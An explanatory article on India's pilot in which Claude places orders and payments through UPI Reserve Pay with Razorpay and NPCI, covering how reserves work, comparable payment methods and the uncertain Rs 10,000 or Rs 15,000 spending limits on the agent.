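# UPI Reserve Pay and the limits on Claude's spending in India's agentic payments pilot

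## The pilot in Claude and the payment system behind it

UPI Reserve Pay is a feature of the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's system for instant payments from bank accounts and linked credit. A user sets money aside for one merchant, who can then take several payments from it without the user entering a PIN for each. In February 2026, the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, and Razorpay, an Indian payments company, announced a pilot that uses this feature to let Claude, an AI assistant developed by the American company Anthropic, shop for users. In the pilot, Claude works as an AI agent, which means it acts for the user by picking the goods, placing the order and starting the payment.

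Razorpay (2026) gave an example in its release of 20 February. A user tells Claude they are craving samosas and chai, and asks it to order some from a favourite restaurant for their team at the office. Claude checks the options on Zomato, a restaurant-delivery service, and shows them in the chat. The user confirms once, and Claude places the order through Razorpay's payment software, so the user never has to leave the conversation for a checkout page or a payment app. The request doesn't include a price, the number of portions or the restaurant's name, so Claude has to settle those with the user or work them out from past orders, and the bill depends on how it does so.

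Before all this, the user approves a spending limit for Zomato, and the user's bank blocks that sum for Zomato's later use. The blocked sum is the reserve, and each payment Zomato takes from it is a debit.

### What each party does

Claude handles the conversation and the choice of goods but never holds the money. Harshil Mathur, Razorpay's chief executive, told the news site TechCrunch in October 2025 that AI companies would get no access to payment data, according to BusinessGhana's reprint of the story, *India pilots AI chatbot-led e-commerce with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in the mix*. He was speaking at the launch of an earlier pilot in ChatGPT, and Razorpay did not repeat the assurance in its release on Claude.

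Razorpay connects the chat, the merchant and UPI. Merchants already use Razorpay to accept payments, and it has built software that lets them sell inside a chatbot. Once Claude places an order, this software turns it into a debit request. Zomato, the merchant, supplies the menu and prices, accepts the order, arranges delivery and receives the money.

NPCI writes the rules of UPI and operates the network that carries payment messages between banks. India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, set up NPCI with commercial banks to run shared payment systems. The issuing bank, not NPCI, holds customer deposits. This is the bank that holds the user's account or issued the credit behind the payment. It blocks the reserve and pays each debit from it.

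Users link accounts, enter their UPI PIN and manage standing approvals in a UPI app. PhonePe and Google Pay handle more than 80% of transactions, and NPCI's own app, BHIM, handles about 1%, according to The Next Web's *India's payments chief says AI will drive UPI* (2026). In the pilot, the user approves and withdraws the spending limit in the app but doesn't need the app for orders in between. Razorpay did not name the issuing banks or the UPI apps that support the pilot.

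### An ordinary UPI purchase

Many millions of Indians pay by UPI out of habit. Seth (2026), in *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments*, cites NPCI's figures for August 2026: 24.51 billion transactions worth Rs 29.82 trillion, which comes to an average of roughly Rs 1,200 each. A purchase in a shop goes like this:

1. The customer opens a UPI app and scans the merchant's QR code, a square pattern that encodes the merchant's payment address. On a website, the checkout page passes the same details to the app.
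2. The app shows the payee, and the customer enters or checks the amount.
3. The customer types the UPI PIN, a secret number that belongs to the bank account.
4. The app sends the payment request, with the PIN in encrypted form, through NPCI's network to the issuing bank. The bank checks the PIN and debits the account, and the merchant's bank credits the merchant. All of this takes seconds.

Online card payments usually require a different proof, a one-time password (OTP) that the bank sends to the customer's phone and the customer enters at checkout. NPCI also owns RuPay, a card network like Visa and Mastercard. Users can link RuPay credit cards to a UPI app, so a UPI payment sometimes draws on a line of credit instead of a deposit.

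The PIN in the third step gives the bank evidence that the account holder is present, and by entering it, that person agrees to pay this amount to this payee. An AI agent can do everything up to that point, but then it has to wait. Razorpay, in a post on its ChatGPT pilot, called this the "human-in-the-loop" problem, because the AI finds the item but the person has to enter a PIN or an OTP to complete the purchase. The company said the friction of this manual step holds back autonomous shopping, but conceded that the step was "necessary for security".

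In the pilot, the user enters the PIN when approving the spending limit, before there is an order or a price to look at, and not at each purchase. The PIN therefore shows the bank that the account holder is willing to let Zomato draw up to a certain sum, but not that they want these samosas. In the example, the user does see the order and agree to it in the chat, but a chat reply is a different kind of evidence from a PIN that the issuing bank has checked.

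### What is on record about the pilot

*NPCI, Anthropic test AI-driven shopping pilot using UPI payments* (Patil, 2026) gave the first public account of the pilot on 18 February, two days before the formal announcement. It reported that NPCI and Anthropic were testing the service, citing Sohini Rajola, NPCI's executive director for growth. NPCI was running it with a closed user group, a restricted set of testers, ahead of a broader release, and the agent could make transactions of up to Rs 15,000. Razorpay and NPCI formally announced the pilot on 20 February at the India AI Impact Summit, which NPCI (2026) dates to 16–20 February in New Delhi, and demonstrated it there. Razorpay said the platform was in a pilot phase "with a small group of users". Its blog post on the launch (Razorpay, 2026) invited readers to sign up for early access.

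Some coverage made the launch sound bigger than it was. *Razorpay, NPCI launch Agentic Payments on Anthropic's Claude* (Das, 2026) ran under a headline about Zomato, Swiggy and Zepto going live, but it described a pilot with a limited user base.

The accounts also differ on the merchants. Patil's first report listed BigBasket, the Tata group's online grocer, along with Zomato and Swiggy Instamart, Swiggy's grocery delivery arm. The next day, in the introduction to an interview with Rajola, Patil mentioned BigBasket and Swiggy (*NPCI & Anthropic Test AI-Driven Shopping*, 2026). Razorpay's release lists Zomato, Swiggy and Zepto, a rapid grocery delivery service. It omits BigBasket, whose place in the pilot remains unclear. Neither NPCI nor Razorpay has explained the difference. It may be partly because Patil was listing the shops that users could expect "once live", and added that details of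 the participating merchants were not yet available. Razorpay's list is the better guide to the pilot because it is more recent and comes from the company that connects the merchants.

NPCI and Razorpay had connected other assistants to UPI before Claude. On 8 October 2025, NPCI gave a live demonstration of ordering from merchants through AI platforms such as Google's Gemini, as FinTech BizNews' *Agentic AI-Based IoT Payment With UPI Demonstrated* (2025) and FF News' *NPCI Showcases Live Demonstration of Agentic AI-based IoT Payments with UPI* (2025) reported. NPCI launched Reserve Pay at the Global Fintech Fest that same week, according to Inc42's *NPCI Announces Four New UPI Launches During GFF Day 2* (2025). On 9 October, Razorpay (2025) announced a pilot in ChatGPT with NPCI and OpenAI. BigBasket was among the first merchants, and Axis Bank and Airtel Payments Bank were the banking partners.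 That pilot used two UPI features, Reserve Pay and UPI Circle, the second of which lets an account holder allow another person, device or software profile to pay from the account within limits. Razorpay mentioned only Reserve Pay for Claude. Rajola told Patil that the earlier work with ChatGPT and Gemini had linked chat to payments, balance checks and some shopping, and that the Claude pilot extended it to the whole purchase, from finding a product to fulfilling the order.

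### Anthropic's part, and the state of the pilot in late 2026

Anthropic has published very little about the pilot. In its announcement of a new Bengaluru office on 16 February 2026, four days before the release, Anthropic described Razorpay only as a company that uses AI in its risk systems and operations. It also wrote that Swiggy lets people order groceries and book restaurant tables through Claude using the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic created for connecting AI applications to outside systems. It did not mention NPCI, UPI or a payments pilot. The descriptions of what Claude does in the pilot therefore come from Razorpay and NPCI, which both have a product to promote. Anthropic has not publicly explained what it has built or tested to keep Claude's purchases in line with what users ask for.

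Wider release has been slow. In October 2025, according to BusinessGhana's reprint, Mathur expected the Gemini and Claude integrations to reach consumers within a few weeks, but four months later the Claude version was a closed pilot. In June 2026 The Next Web reported that no wider rollout had followed NPCI's demonstrations with Razorpay. In August Razorpay's blog post still described a pilot with a closed user group, and its product page listed Reserve Pay as live and UPI Circle as "coming soon", although the company had presented the ChatGPT pilot as built on both.

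NPCI has been preparing a general standard, the Unified Agent Protocol (UAP), for registering, verifying and authorising AI agents on UPI. It planned to launch the standard in Mumbai on 10 September 2026, but told the payments industry the evening before that the launch was on hold because the Reserve Bank had not yet given the required clearance, according to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026). People who knew of the decision expected NPCI to spend some months on the open concerns, including user protection and liability when an agent goes wrong. The delay does not by itself stop the Claude pilot, which runs on Reserve Pay and does not depend on the new standard, but it means the pilot has gone ahead without common rules for agents.

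The companies have kept working together in other ways. On 10 September, Mathrubhumi's *NPCI building AI platform on Claude as India pushes wider enterprise adoption* (2026) quoted Irina Ghose, Anthropic's India head, on the platform NPCI is building on Claude for businesses and developers. She gave no news of the shopping pilot. Razorpay has also expanded to other chat services. Radar Digital's *Razorpay integrates payments into Meta's AI on WhatsApp* (2026) reported that it added payments to Meta's business agent on WhatsApp in November.

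As of early December 2026, Anthropic, NPCI and Razorpay have not published the number of people in the Claude pilot, the number or value of their orders, any merchants beyond those in the February accounts, or a date for general release. They have also released no figures on mistaken orders, refunds or disputes, so anyone judging the controls has to rely on descriptions of how they are meant to work.

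In another of Razorpay's examples, a user asks Claude to order dinner for two from a highly rated restaurant on Swiggy for less than Rs 1,000. The issuing bank knows the separate limit set by the reserve that the user approved for Swiggy, because it blocked that money, but Razorpay describes no way for the bank to learn of the Rs 1,000 limit. If Claude misread the request and ordered a dinner for Rs 1,400, and the reserve still held that much, the bank would have no evident reason to refuse the debit.

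An agent's spending authority is the set of payments it can cause without a further approval that the payment system itself checks. In this example, that authority is wider than the user's instruction. How much wider depends on the size of the reserve, the terms of the approval, and what Claude, Razorpay and Swiggy each check before the request reaches the bank.

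## How a Reserve Pay reserve works, from approval to release

The issuing bank blocks a reserve for one merchant until a fixed date. The money stays in the user's account, or within the limit of their credit card, but the user can't spend it elsewhere while the block lasts. The reserve is based on a mandate, which is the user's advance approval for a payee to take money on stated terms. Here the terms are the merchant, the maximum sum and the dates.

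### Where the feature came from

Before the feature was called Reserve Pay, the Reserve Bank announced on 7 December 2022 that it would add "single block and multiple debits" to UPI, as Jose reported in *RBI Introduces Single-Block-And-Multiple-Debit Functionality In UPI* (2022). The bank intended it for purchases delivered some time after the order, such as online shopping, hotel bookings and investments in securities, according to Free Press Journal's *As UPI adds new feature to help customers, Bharat Bill opens up*. Shaktikanta Das, then the bank's governor, said a customer would block funds for a merchant and debits could follow whenever needed.

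Share trading was the first use, in a trial that began on 1 January 2024. Investors blocked money in their own bank accounts, and a clearing corporation, which settles trades, took it only after a trade was confirmed. This history comes from *NPCI Circulars*, an AI-generated index of NPCI's rules for stockbrokers and other financial firms. According to the index, NPCI's operating circular (OC) 200 of 31 July 2024 required all banks and apps on its network to support single block, multiple debits by 30 November that year. NPCI's own list of circulars confirms the number and the title.

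OC 228, of 8 October 2025, gave the feature the name UPI Reserve Pay. The index attributes these rules to it:

- A user may have only one active reserve with each merchant.
- A failed debit may have up to three retries within 24 hours.
- The money may come from a savings, current or overdraft account, a RuPay credit card or a credit line that a bank has approved in advance.
- The issuing bank must notify the user of every creation, change, debit, cancellation and expiry.

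The index warns readers to check the circular itself before relying on an entry, and it is the only source here for the retry rule. NPCI's *Brand Guideline*, a set of design rules for merchants, banks and apps, confirms that users can draw on bank accounts, credit cards and credit lines. It also requires push notifications for new reserves, changes and debits.

Banks seem to allow fewer reserves than the circular does. According to *UPI Reserve Pay (SBMD) FAQs* from Pine Labs, another Indian payments company, issuing banks currently allow each user only one reserve, whichever merchant it is for. A customer of such a bank couldn't keep reserves for Zomato, Swiggy and Zepto at the same time. The restriction also confines an agent to one merchant's reserve, but this safeguard may not last, because Pine Labs expects banks to relax it.

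### Setting up a reserve

To set up a reserve, the merchant's software first registers the customer's name, phone number and email address with Razorpay, according to *Integrate UPI Reserve Pay*, the company's guide for merchants' programmers. It then sends Razorpay an order with the type of mandate, the maximum sum and an expiry date. The order must also set the frequency to "as presented", which lets the merchant decide when to make debits. The guide covers merchants in general, but the Claude pilot probably works in much the same way, because Razorpay's product page for the same service, *UPI Reserve Pay*, offers videos of it in ChatGPT and Gemini as examples.

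Razorpay replies with a link that opens the user's UPI app and fills in the terms. In the sample link, the payee is Big Basket, the maximum is Rs 2 and the mandate runs from 19 to 30 December 2025. The link also includes the setting `block=Y`. *UPI AutoPay*, from the payments company NDPS, explains that this setting gives the payee authority to have funds blocked. Another setting, `rev=N`, seems to mean that the payer can't revoke the mandate, although NPCI requires merchants to offer cancellation. The merchant can add a description of up to 50 characters for the user to read in the app. The sample link doesn't describe a basket of goods, an order or a condition such as delivery.

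In the UPI app, the user chooses where the money will come from. A reserve on a bank account holds part of the deposit, which can keep earning interest, as Cashfree's *Overview* of its Reserve Pay service notes. A reserve on a RuPay credit card holds part of the credit limit instead.

Four UPI apps support Reserve Pay so far, according to Razorpay: BHIM, INDMoney, Navi and Paytm. Pine Labs lists PhonePe and Google Pay, which together handle most UPI payments, as "coming soon", so someone who uses only those two would have to install another app. Razorpay and Cashfree name the same eight banks for savings accounts, including the State Bank of India, ICICI Bank and Axis Bank, as well as nine credit card issuers and six credit line issuers. Pine Labs gives a similar list of savings banks in one answer but only ICICI and Axis in another, which it probably hasn't updated.

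Reserves are also limited to certain types of merchant. Pine Labs lists nine merchant category codes that can use them, including those for grocery stores, fast-food restaurants, pharmacies and taxis, and expects NPCI to add more. The code for jewellers isn't on the list, so an agent can't use a reserve to buy from one, even if it has misunderstood its task.

Once the user has chosen an account and entered the UPI PIN, the issuing bank checks the PIN and blocks the sum. Several parties now have a record of the reserve:

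- NPCI generates a reference number for the mandate and sends it to the UPI app. NDPS describes this step for the share-trading version, and the shopping version presumably has it too.
- The issuing bank tracks the block in its payment switch, the system that handles its payment messages, according to M2P Fintech's *UPI Reserve Pay Explained*.
- The merchant receives a message, `token.confirmed`, which tells it that the mandate is active and that it can start taking payments, as Razorpay explains.
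- The user receives a push notification.

The token in that message is a code that the merchant must include in each later debit request. Razorpay describes it as the key that allows payments without a PIN. It belongs to one merchant's account, and Razorpay's rules bar other merchants from using it. If Claude confused two shops when placing an order, Zepto still couldn't collect money that the user had set aside for Zomato.

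### Taking a payment

For each purchase, the merchant creates an order for the exact amount, then sends a payment request with the order number, the customer's number and the token. The user doesn't need to do anything at this point.

The first check is on the balance. The amount left in a reserve is the sum that the bank blocked minus all the debits so far:

remaining balance = blocked amount − total debits

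If a merchant requests more than the available balance, the request fails. Pine Labs' *UPI Reserve Pay Integration Steps* lists a specific error for this case, with instructions to check the balance and retry with an amount that fits. The merchant also can't take money after the mandate expires.

There may be no limit on a single payment other than the reserve itself. Razorpay's token record has a field for the maximum debit, but in its samples this equals the whole reserve. With those settings, one large order could empty the reserve. A user who wants the bank to enforce a limit of Rs 500 per order would have to reserve only Rs 500.

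After a debit, the issuing bank sends the user a push notification, and the merchant receives a message that the payment succeeded or failed. The notification can alert the user to a mistake but can't prevent it, because the money has already gone. Razorpay also promises that users can see the reserved sum and remaining balance in their UPI app, and NPCI requires merchants to show the same details and a payment history in their own apps. A person who orders by chatting with Claude may open neither app for weeks, so the notification is likely to be all they see unless they check.

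Razorpay, Cashfree and Pine Labs all describe debits without a PIN. Setu's *ReservePlus (Single block multi-debit mandate)* instead describes the customer receiving a request in the UPI app and entering the PIN again for each debit. If the pilot worked that way, Claude couldn't complete any purchase alone, and most of the concerns about its spending would disappear. Setu's page uses the older term for the feature, so it may describe an earlier version. This section follows Razorpay's account because Razorpay runs the payments in the pilot.

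### Changing, ending and releasing the reserve

A user can change the sum or the end date in either the merchant's app or the UPI app. In NPCI's prescribed screens, a change started in the merchant's app continues in the UPI app. This should stop a merchant, or an agent working through the merchant, from raising the limit without the user. The UPI app sends a push notification when the change has gone through.

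According to Pine Labs' *UPI Reserve Pay*, a reserve ends when the merchant uses up the money, the mandate expires or the customer revokes it. Companies disagree about whether the customer can revoke it in the UPI app or has to ask the merchant.

The merchant can also release the money by cancelling the token, using a command described in Razorpay's *Manage Mandates and Tokens*. Razorpay then asks NPCI to end the mandate. The merchant gets a message that the cancellation has begun, and the user gets the remaining money back instantly once the cancellation is complete. The request can fail, usually because of a problem at the user's bank. Deleting the token from Razorpay's database without cancelling it first does not release the money, because the mandate stays in force.

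If nobody cancels a mandate, which can last up to 90 days, Razorpay starts releasing the money ten minutes before the mandate expires. Users may not see a credit on their bank statement, because the money never left the account and the bank may only raise the available balance. *UPI Reserve Pay*, from the payments company PayU, says that the customer's bank releases the money, but that PayU has built its own way to end mandates on time so that less money stays on hold. This hints that banks don't always release the money promptly, though PayU gives no figures.

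### A reserve of Rs 3,000, day by day

Suppose a user has Rs 10,000 in a savings account. On 1 March they approve a Rs 3,000 reserve for an online grocer, ending on 31 March. Claude places three orders that month, and the grocer refunds Rs 300 of the second order for a missing item.

| Date and event | Total debits (Rs) | Left in the reserve (Rs) | Free to spend elsewhere (Rs) | Total in the account (Rs) |
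| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1 March: bank blocks Rs 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 March: first order, Rs 850 | 850 | 2,150 | 7,000 | 9,150 |
| 11 March: second order, Rs 1,200 | 2,050 | 950 | 7,000 | 7,950 |
| 12 March: refund of Rs 300 | 2,050 | 950 | 7,300 | 8,250 |
| 20 March: third order, Rs 600 | 2,650 | 350 | 7,300 | 7,650 |
| 31 March: bank releases Rs 350 | 2,650 | 0 | 7,650 | 7,650 |

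The user has paid Rs 2,350 for groceries, which is the three orders minus the refund. The refund went back to the account, but the reserve stayed at Rs 950. Cashfree says that it handles such a refund like any other UPI refund and that the refund doesn't increase the original limit. Razorpay doesn't discuss this, but it defines the debited amount as the running total of successful debits, which a refund would not reduce.

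If Claude had tried to buy Rs 1,100 of groceries on 13 March, the debit would have failed because the refund had not gone back into the reserve. With the refund, Rs 1,250 would have been available. The user could have raised the limit or paid in the usual way, but couldn't have opened a second reserve with the same grocer, because OC 228 reportedly allows only one at a time.

The rule is inconvenient for a shopper but useful as a control. If an agent ordered the wrong thing, got a refund and ordered again, each order would use up more of the reserve. The debits could never total more than Rs 3,000, so a string of errors would end even if nobody noticed it. The agent could still waste the user's time, and the user would still have to wait for the refunds.

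### Whether the money waits for delivery

The bank blocks one sum for the merchant, often before there is any order, and the merchant decides when to take its share. The bank doesn't hold the money for each order and pay the merchant once the goods arrive, though a reader could easily conclude that it does from an article by IBEF, a body that promotes Indian business abroad. When the Reserve Bank announced the feature, IBEF's *RBI introduces single block and multiple debits functionality in UPI* described the funds as secure in the account until actual delivery.

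Some merchants leave the money with the customer until they have provided something for it. Razorpay gives the examples of a taxi company that takes the fare at the end of the ride, a hotel that charges after check-in, and an online marketplace that pays each seller as the items ship. Cashfree suggests that a clothes shop could let customers try things on at home and charge them only for what they keep.

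Other merchants collect the money when the customer orders. In Razorpay's example, a customer of a quick-delivery app has a reserve of Rs 2,000, and the app debits Rs 400 for an order on Monday and Rs 600 for another on Wednesday. The Claude pilot is closer to this example because Razorpay's software turns an order into a debit request, so the customer probably pays for the samosas before they are delivered.

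In all these examples, the payment request includes the amount, the order number, the customer, the token and some contact details, and the merchant can add notes. Razorpay doesn't ask for proof of delivery, and none of the payment companies describes a step where the bank or NPCI checks for it. Waiting for delivery is therefore the merchant's policy, and the user has to trust the merchant to follow it.

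Share trading has a safeguard that shopping lacks, because the clearing corporation takes an investor's money only once the trade is confirmed. If Claude orders dinner, the restaurant platform collecting the payment also decides when it is due.

The timing of the charge also matters when Claude gets an order wrong. If the merchant charges on delivery, the user may spot the mistake and cancel before any money leaves the reserve. If the charge comes at the time of the order, the reserve shrinks by the full price and the user needs a refund.

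### Reserve Pay compared with other ways to set money aside

Indian shoppers already have several ways to approve a payment before they know the final bill, and these are easy to confuse with Reserve Pay. They differ in who holds the money in the meantime and in how much the merchant can do without asking the shopper again.

| Method | Who holds the money before a payment | How many payments | What ends the permission |
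| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UPI Reserve Pay | The user's bank, which blocks it for one merchant | Many, up to the blocked sum | Full use, cancellation, or expiry after at most 90 days |
| Wallet | The wallet company, once the user has loaded it | Many, up to the balance | The balance runs out or the user closes the wallet |
| Card hold | The bank that issued the card, which blocks the money or part of the credit limit | Usually one | Payment, cancellation, or expiry after about 7 days |
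| One-time UPI mandate | The user's bank, which blocks it for one merchant | One, up to the blocked sum | Payment, cancellation, or expiry after at most 60 days |
| UPI AutoPay | The user's bank, without a block | Repeated, usually on a schedule | The end date or cancellation by the user |

Of the payment methods in everyday use, a wallet is the most similar to a reserve, and Cashfree suggests that merchants use reserves as wallets inside their apps. But the user of an ordinary wallet has to pay money in before shopping and get any unspent money back from the wallet company, while unspent money in a reserve is still in the bank. A general wallet also restricts an agent less, because the balance can be spent at any merchant that accepts the wallet.

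Hotels often use a card hold to block a deposit at check-in, then charge the final bill at the end of the stay. A card hold covers a single booking or purchase and lapses quickly. The durations in the table for card holds and one-time mandates come from PayU, which advertises Reserve Pay's longer hold as an advantage. The longer hold is an advantage for merchants, but for a user with an agent, it also means that a forgotten reserve can remain open to new orders for three months.

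The one-time UPI mandate is the closest equivalent to Reserve Pay, but it fits the idea of holding money until an order is complete much better. In Cashfree's *UPI One-Time Mandate*, the customer approves a block for one order in the UPI app, and the merchant collects any amount up to the block after fulfilment. If the order falls through, the merchant releases the money. If that release fails, Cashfree retries up to three times. A block that is never released ends on its expiry date. The merchant still chooses when to collect, so it is up to the merchant to wait for delivery, but the money can't pay for a second order.

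UPI AutoPay is for subscriptions and regular bills. According to Google's *Manage AutoPay*, the user enters a PIN to set it up and chooses how often the payee can collect, such as weekly or monthly. This schedule suits a phone bill better than an unplanned food order. The bank doesn't set any money aside, so a payment can fail if the account is empty on the day. Pine Labs notes that AutoPay customers get notice 24 hours before a payment, while Reserve Pay customers don't.

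Of these methods, the one-time mandate would restrict an agent's spending the most. Claude could fill the basket and work out the price, but the user would have to approve the amount of each order with their PIN, and the bank would refuse a second debit. This would bring back the manual step that Razorpay set out to remove. Reserve Pay doesn't require approval for each order but limits the total one merchant can take, so its protection depends heavily on how high that limit is.

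## How much the agent can spend: the Rs 10,000 and Rs 15,000 limits

The published limit on a shopper's reserve is Rs 10,000 per merchant for up to 90 days, but the only figure on record for the Claude pilot is Rs 15,000. Patil wrote in Business Today on 18 February 2026 that users could set a payment limit and let the agent "make transactions of up to Rs. 15,000". Patil's source for the pilot was Sohini Rajola of NPCI, but Patil didn't quote her on this figure or explain whether it applies per payment, per merchant or per month. Razorpay gave no figure in its release two days later.

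The evidence for Rs 10,000 is much better. Razorpay's product page lists it as the maximum for a reserve, and Cashfree gives the same amount and duration. Pine Labs says NPCI sets the limit. The AI-generated index *NPCI Circulars* traces it to OC 228, the October 2025 circular that named the feature, and describes the feature as meant for online merchants with small, frequent sales. Lawrbit's *What's New in UPI*, a legal summary of that month's changes, gives the same figures.

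The general limit was still about Rs 10,000 in September 2026, so it had not risen to Rs 15,000 in the months after Patil's article. Apetrei's *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (2026) put the banks' current limit on a block at USD 105.44, or about Rs 10,000, for up to 90 days. Apetrei was summarising a Reuters story that Deccan Chronicle ran as *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026). The story cited three people familiar with the plans for a national framework.

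### UPI Circle and its Rs 15,000 a month

The sum of Rs 15,000 does appear in the rules of UPI Circle, the feature that lets someone else pay from a user's account. The Reserve Bank's governor launched it in August 2024, according to NPCI's *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024). NPCI calls the account holder the primary user and the person who pays from the account the secondary user. The primary user chooses between two kinds of delegation:

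- Under full delegation, the secondary user starts and completes payments alone. The limits are Rs 5,000 for each payment and Rs 15,000 a month for each delegation.
- Under partial delegation, the secondary user only requests a payment, and the primary user completes it with the UPI PIN. The ordinary UPI limits apply.

Hindustan Times' *RBI Allows NPCI to Raise Transaction Limits in UPI* (2025) reported that the ordinary limit was Rs 1 lakh (Rs 100,000) per payment in April 2025, with higher limits for some types of merchant. Partial delegation thus allows much larger payments than full delegation, but the account holder approves every one. An AI agent could fill a basket and request payment, but it would then have to wait for the account holder to enter the PIN.

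A primary user can have up to five secondary users, and a secondary user can accept delegation from only one primary user. NPCI's *UPI Circle FAQs* explains that under full delegation a primary user can set a monthly maximum, monitor the payments and withdraw permission at any time. NPCI's BHIM app offers full delegation for up to five years with a single approval, according to Outlook Money's *BHIM Rolls Out Delegated UPI Payments With Spending Caps And Long Validity*. The article's examples are all people: older relatives, students on a budget, and employees who pay for fuel or tolls.

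NPCI extended the feature to machines with circular OC 201-B on 8 October 2025, the same day as OC 228. The law firm Khaitan & Co described the circular as a foundation for payments by AI agents, "such as chatbots like ChatGPT". Dubey, in *UPI on Internet of Things*, also lists AI-based software profiles among the things to which a user can delegate payments, along with smart watches and televisions. Their accounts agree on the main limits:

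- Each device or software profile can spend up to Rs 15,000 a month and Rs 5,000 per payment.
- For the first 24 hours after the user links it, a cooling period, it can spend no more than Rs 5,000 in total.
- A user can authorise up to five devices or profiles.
- Payments can go only to merchants in India, not to other people or abroad.

The cooling period gives the user a day to notice a mistaken link or bad behaviour before the agent can spend the rest of the month's allowance. A single order of the maximum size would use up the first day's Rs 5,000. Each linked profile has its own allowance, so someone who linked five would expose up to Rs 75,000 a month. Dubey adds that permission lapses after six months without use.

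It isn't clear that Claude could qualify as a delegate. Only NPCI-approved devices can take part, and Khaitan & Co and Dubey both noted that NPCI had not yet published a list of them. Dubey also reports that banks may enable only "paid software profiles", but doesn't explain the term. If it means a paid subscription, people who use a chatbot for free would be excluded.

### Where the Rs 15,000 figure may come from

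NPCI may have set a higher limit for the pilot alone. It sets the general ceiling and runs the pilot with a closed group of testers, so it could make an exception for them without changing the rule for everyone else. Razorpay calls its published limits "standard" and invites merchants to ask about "custom configurations". Reserves for share trading can already be larger, according to Cashfree, which gives an example of a Rs 5 lakh block.

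But neither NPCI nor Razorpay has announced an exception for Claude, and a custom configuration might affect something other than the maximum amount. The people who spoke to Reuters in September described a change to the limit for agents as a possibility, which is a little odd if NPCI had already tried a higher limit in February. However, they were discussing the general framework and may have had no reason to mention one pilot.

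UPI Circle is a better explanation for the number itself. The amount matches exactly, and Patil's article describes users who "delegate" purchases, the same word NPCI uses for UPI Circle. Khaitan & Co also report that the circular restricts software profiles to a limited group of users at first, similar to the closed group in the Claude pilot. The ChatGPT pilot, which the Claude pilot extends, combined UPI Circle with Reserve Pay.

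However, Razorpay named only Reserve Pay in its release on Claude, and it still listed UPI Circle as "coming soon" in August 2026. Patil's wording also doesn't quite match UPI Circle's limits, which are Rs 15,000 a month in total and Rs 5,000 per payment. An agent couldn't make "transactions of up to" Rs 15,000 under those limits unless the phrase means all of them together. Patil may have described the monthly limit loosely, or may have asked about Claude and received a figure for UPI Circle in general.

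Both numbers could be correct if the pilot uses both features. Each merchant's reserve would then be limited to Rs 10,000, and Claude's total payments to all merchants would be limited to Rs 15,000 a month. Nobody has published such a design, and reports on the ChatGPT pilot don't explain how the two sets of limits work together.

UPI AutoPay, the feature for subscriptions and regular bills, also has a Rs 15,000 threshold. Payments above it need a second factor, usually the UPI PIN, and smaller ones can go through without one. In a December 2023 circular, NPCI implemented the Reserve Bank's decision to raise the threshold to Rs 1 lakh for mutual fund subscriptions, insurance premiums and credit card bills, but not for food or groceries.

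This threshold applies to each payment, so it fits Patil's phrase better than UPI Circle does. An official might well describe Rs 15,000 as the most an agent could pay without a PIN, though users can approve larger payments. In a later circular on AutoPay, NPCI told banks to allow mandates for verified merchants up to the ordinary UPI transaction limits, while keeping the second-factor threshold at Rs 15,000. AutoPay also lacks a reserve and requires notice 24 hours before a payment, which rules out ordering dinner for the same evening. With a Rs 10,000 reserve, the threshold would make no difference, because no debit could reach it.

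The Rs 15,000 figure most likely comes from UPI Circle. Rs 10,000 per merchant is the more likely limit in the pilot, because Razorpay describes a reserve for each merchant, not a monthly allowance for Claude. No public document settles which limit applies, so a cautious user should allow for Rs 15,000.

### The most an agent could spend

The table below shows how much money could leave the account if the agent ordered things the user didn't want, the merchant accepted every order, and the user neither noticed nor cancelled, leaving only the payment limits to restrict spending. It assumes the user has chosen the highest limit available. The amounts don't subtract refunds or the value of any food delivered.

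| Case | Reserve Pay, Rs 10,000 limit | Reserve Pay, if the pilot allows Rs 15,000 per merchant | UPI Circle |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| One merchant | Rs 10,000 | Rs 15,000 | Rs 15,000 in a month |
| Three merchants, one reserve each | Rs 30,000 | Rs 45,000 | Rs 15,000 in a month |
| One large order | Rs 10,000 | Rs 15,000 | Rs 5,000 |
| Twenty orders of Rs 600 in an hour | Rs 9,600 | Rs 12,000 | Rs 12,000, or Rs 4,800 during the first 24 hours |
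| One merchant, limit used up and renewed once | Rs 20,000 | Rs 30,000 | Rs 30,000 over two months |

How much an agent could spend across three merchants depends on how many reserves the user's bank allows. Pine Labs says banks currently allow only one per user, which would cap the agent's spending from reserves at Rs 10,000, or Rs 15,000 with a higher pilot limit. If a bank allowed more, a user with reserves for Zomato, Swiggy and Zepto would have three times as much at risk. Under UPI Circle, the monthly allowance belongs to the device or software profile, so adding merchants doesn't raise the limit.

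Rs 15,000 may instead have been a total for Claude across all merchants. The three-merchant figure in the middle column would then fall from Rs 45,000 to Rs 15,000. Someone would have to add up Claude's debits from separate reserves, possibly at separate banks, and refuse any debit that took the total over the limit. Neither Razorpay nor NPCI has described a system that does this.

The Rs 10,000 reserve pays for sixteen of the twenty orders and has Rs 400 left, so the other four fail. Nothing in Reserve Pay slows the orders down, and an hour may be too short for someone in a meeting to see the bank's notifications and act on them. UPI Circle would do better on the first day, stopping the agent after eight orders, but from the second day it would let all twenty through.

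The user must enter their PIN again to renew a reserve under Reserve Pay, so the agent can spend the Rs 20,000 in the table only if the user approves two reserves of Rs 10,000 each. This protection is weak if the user assumes the first reserve went on ordinary groceries and approves the second without checking the orders.

How often a user can renew a reserve is less certain. In one answer, Cashfree gives the limit as Rs 10,000, valid for up to 90 days. In another, it gives "₹10,000 per month" for most merchants. If the limit is monthly, a user who emptied a reserve early in March couldn't set aside another Rs 10,000 for the same shop until April, and three months of renewals would come to Rs 30,000. None of the other companies mentions a monthly limit. Without one, the user could renew any number of times by entering the PIN each time.

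UPI Circle's allowance renews each month without a new PIN. An agent that used all of it every month would spend Rs 1.8 lakh in a year. If a software profile could get the five-year permission that BHIM offers for people, one approval would cover Rs 9 lakh. UPI Circle limits a single large order more tightly than Reserve Pay does, but it allows much more spending over a long period.

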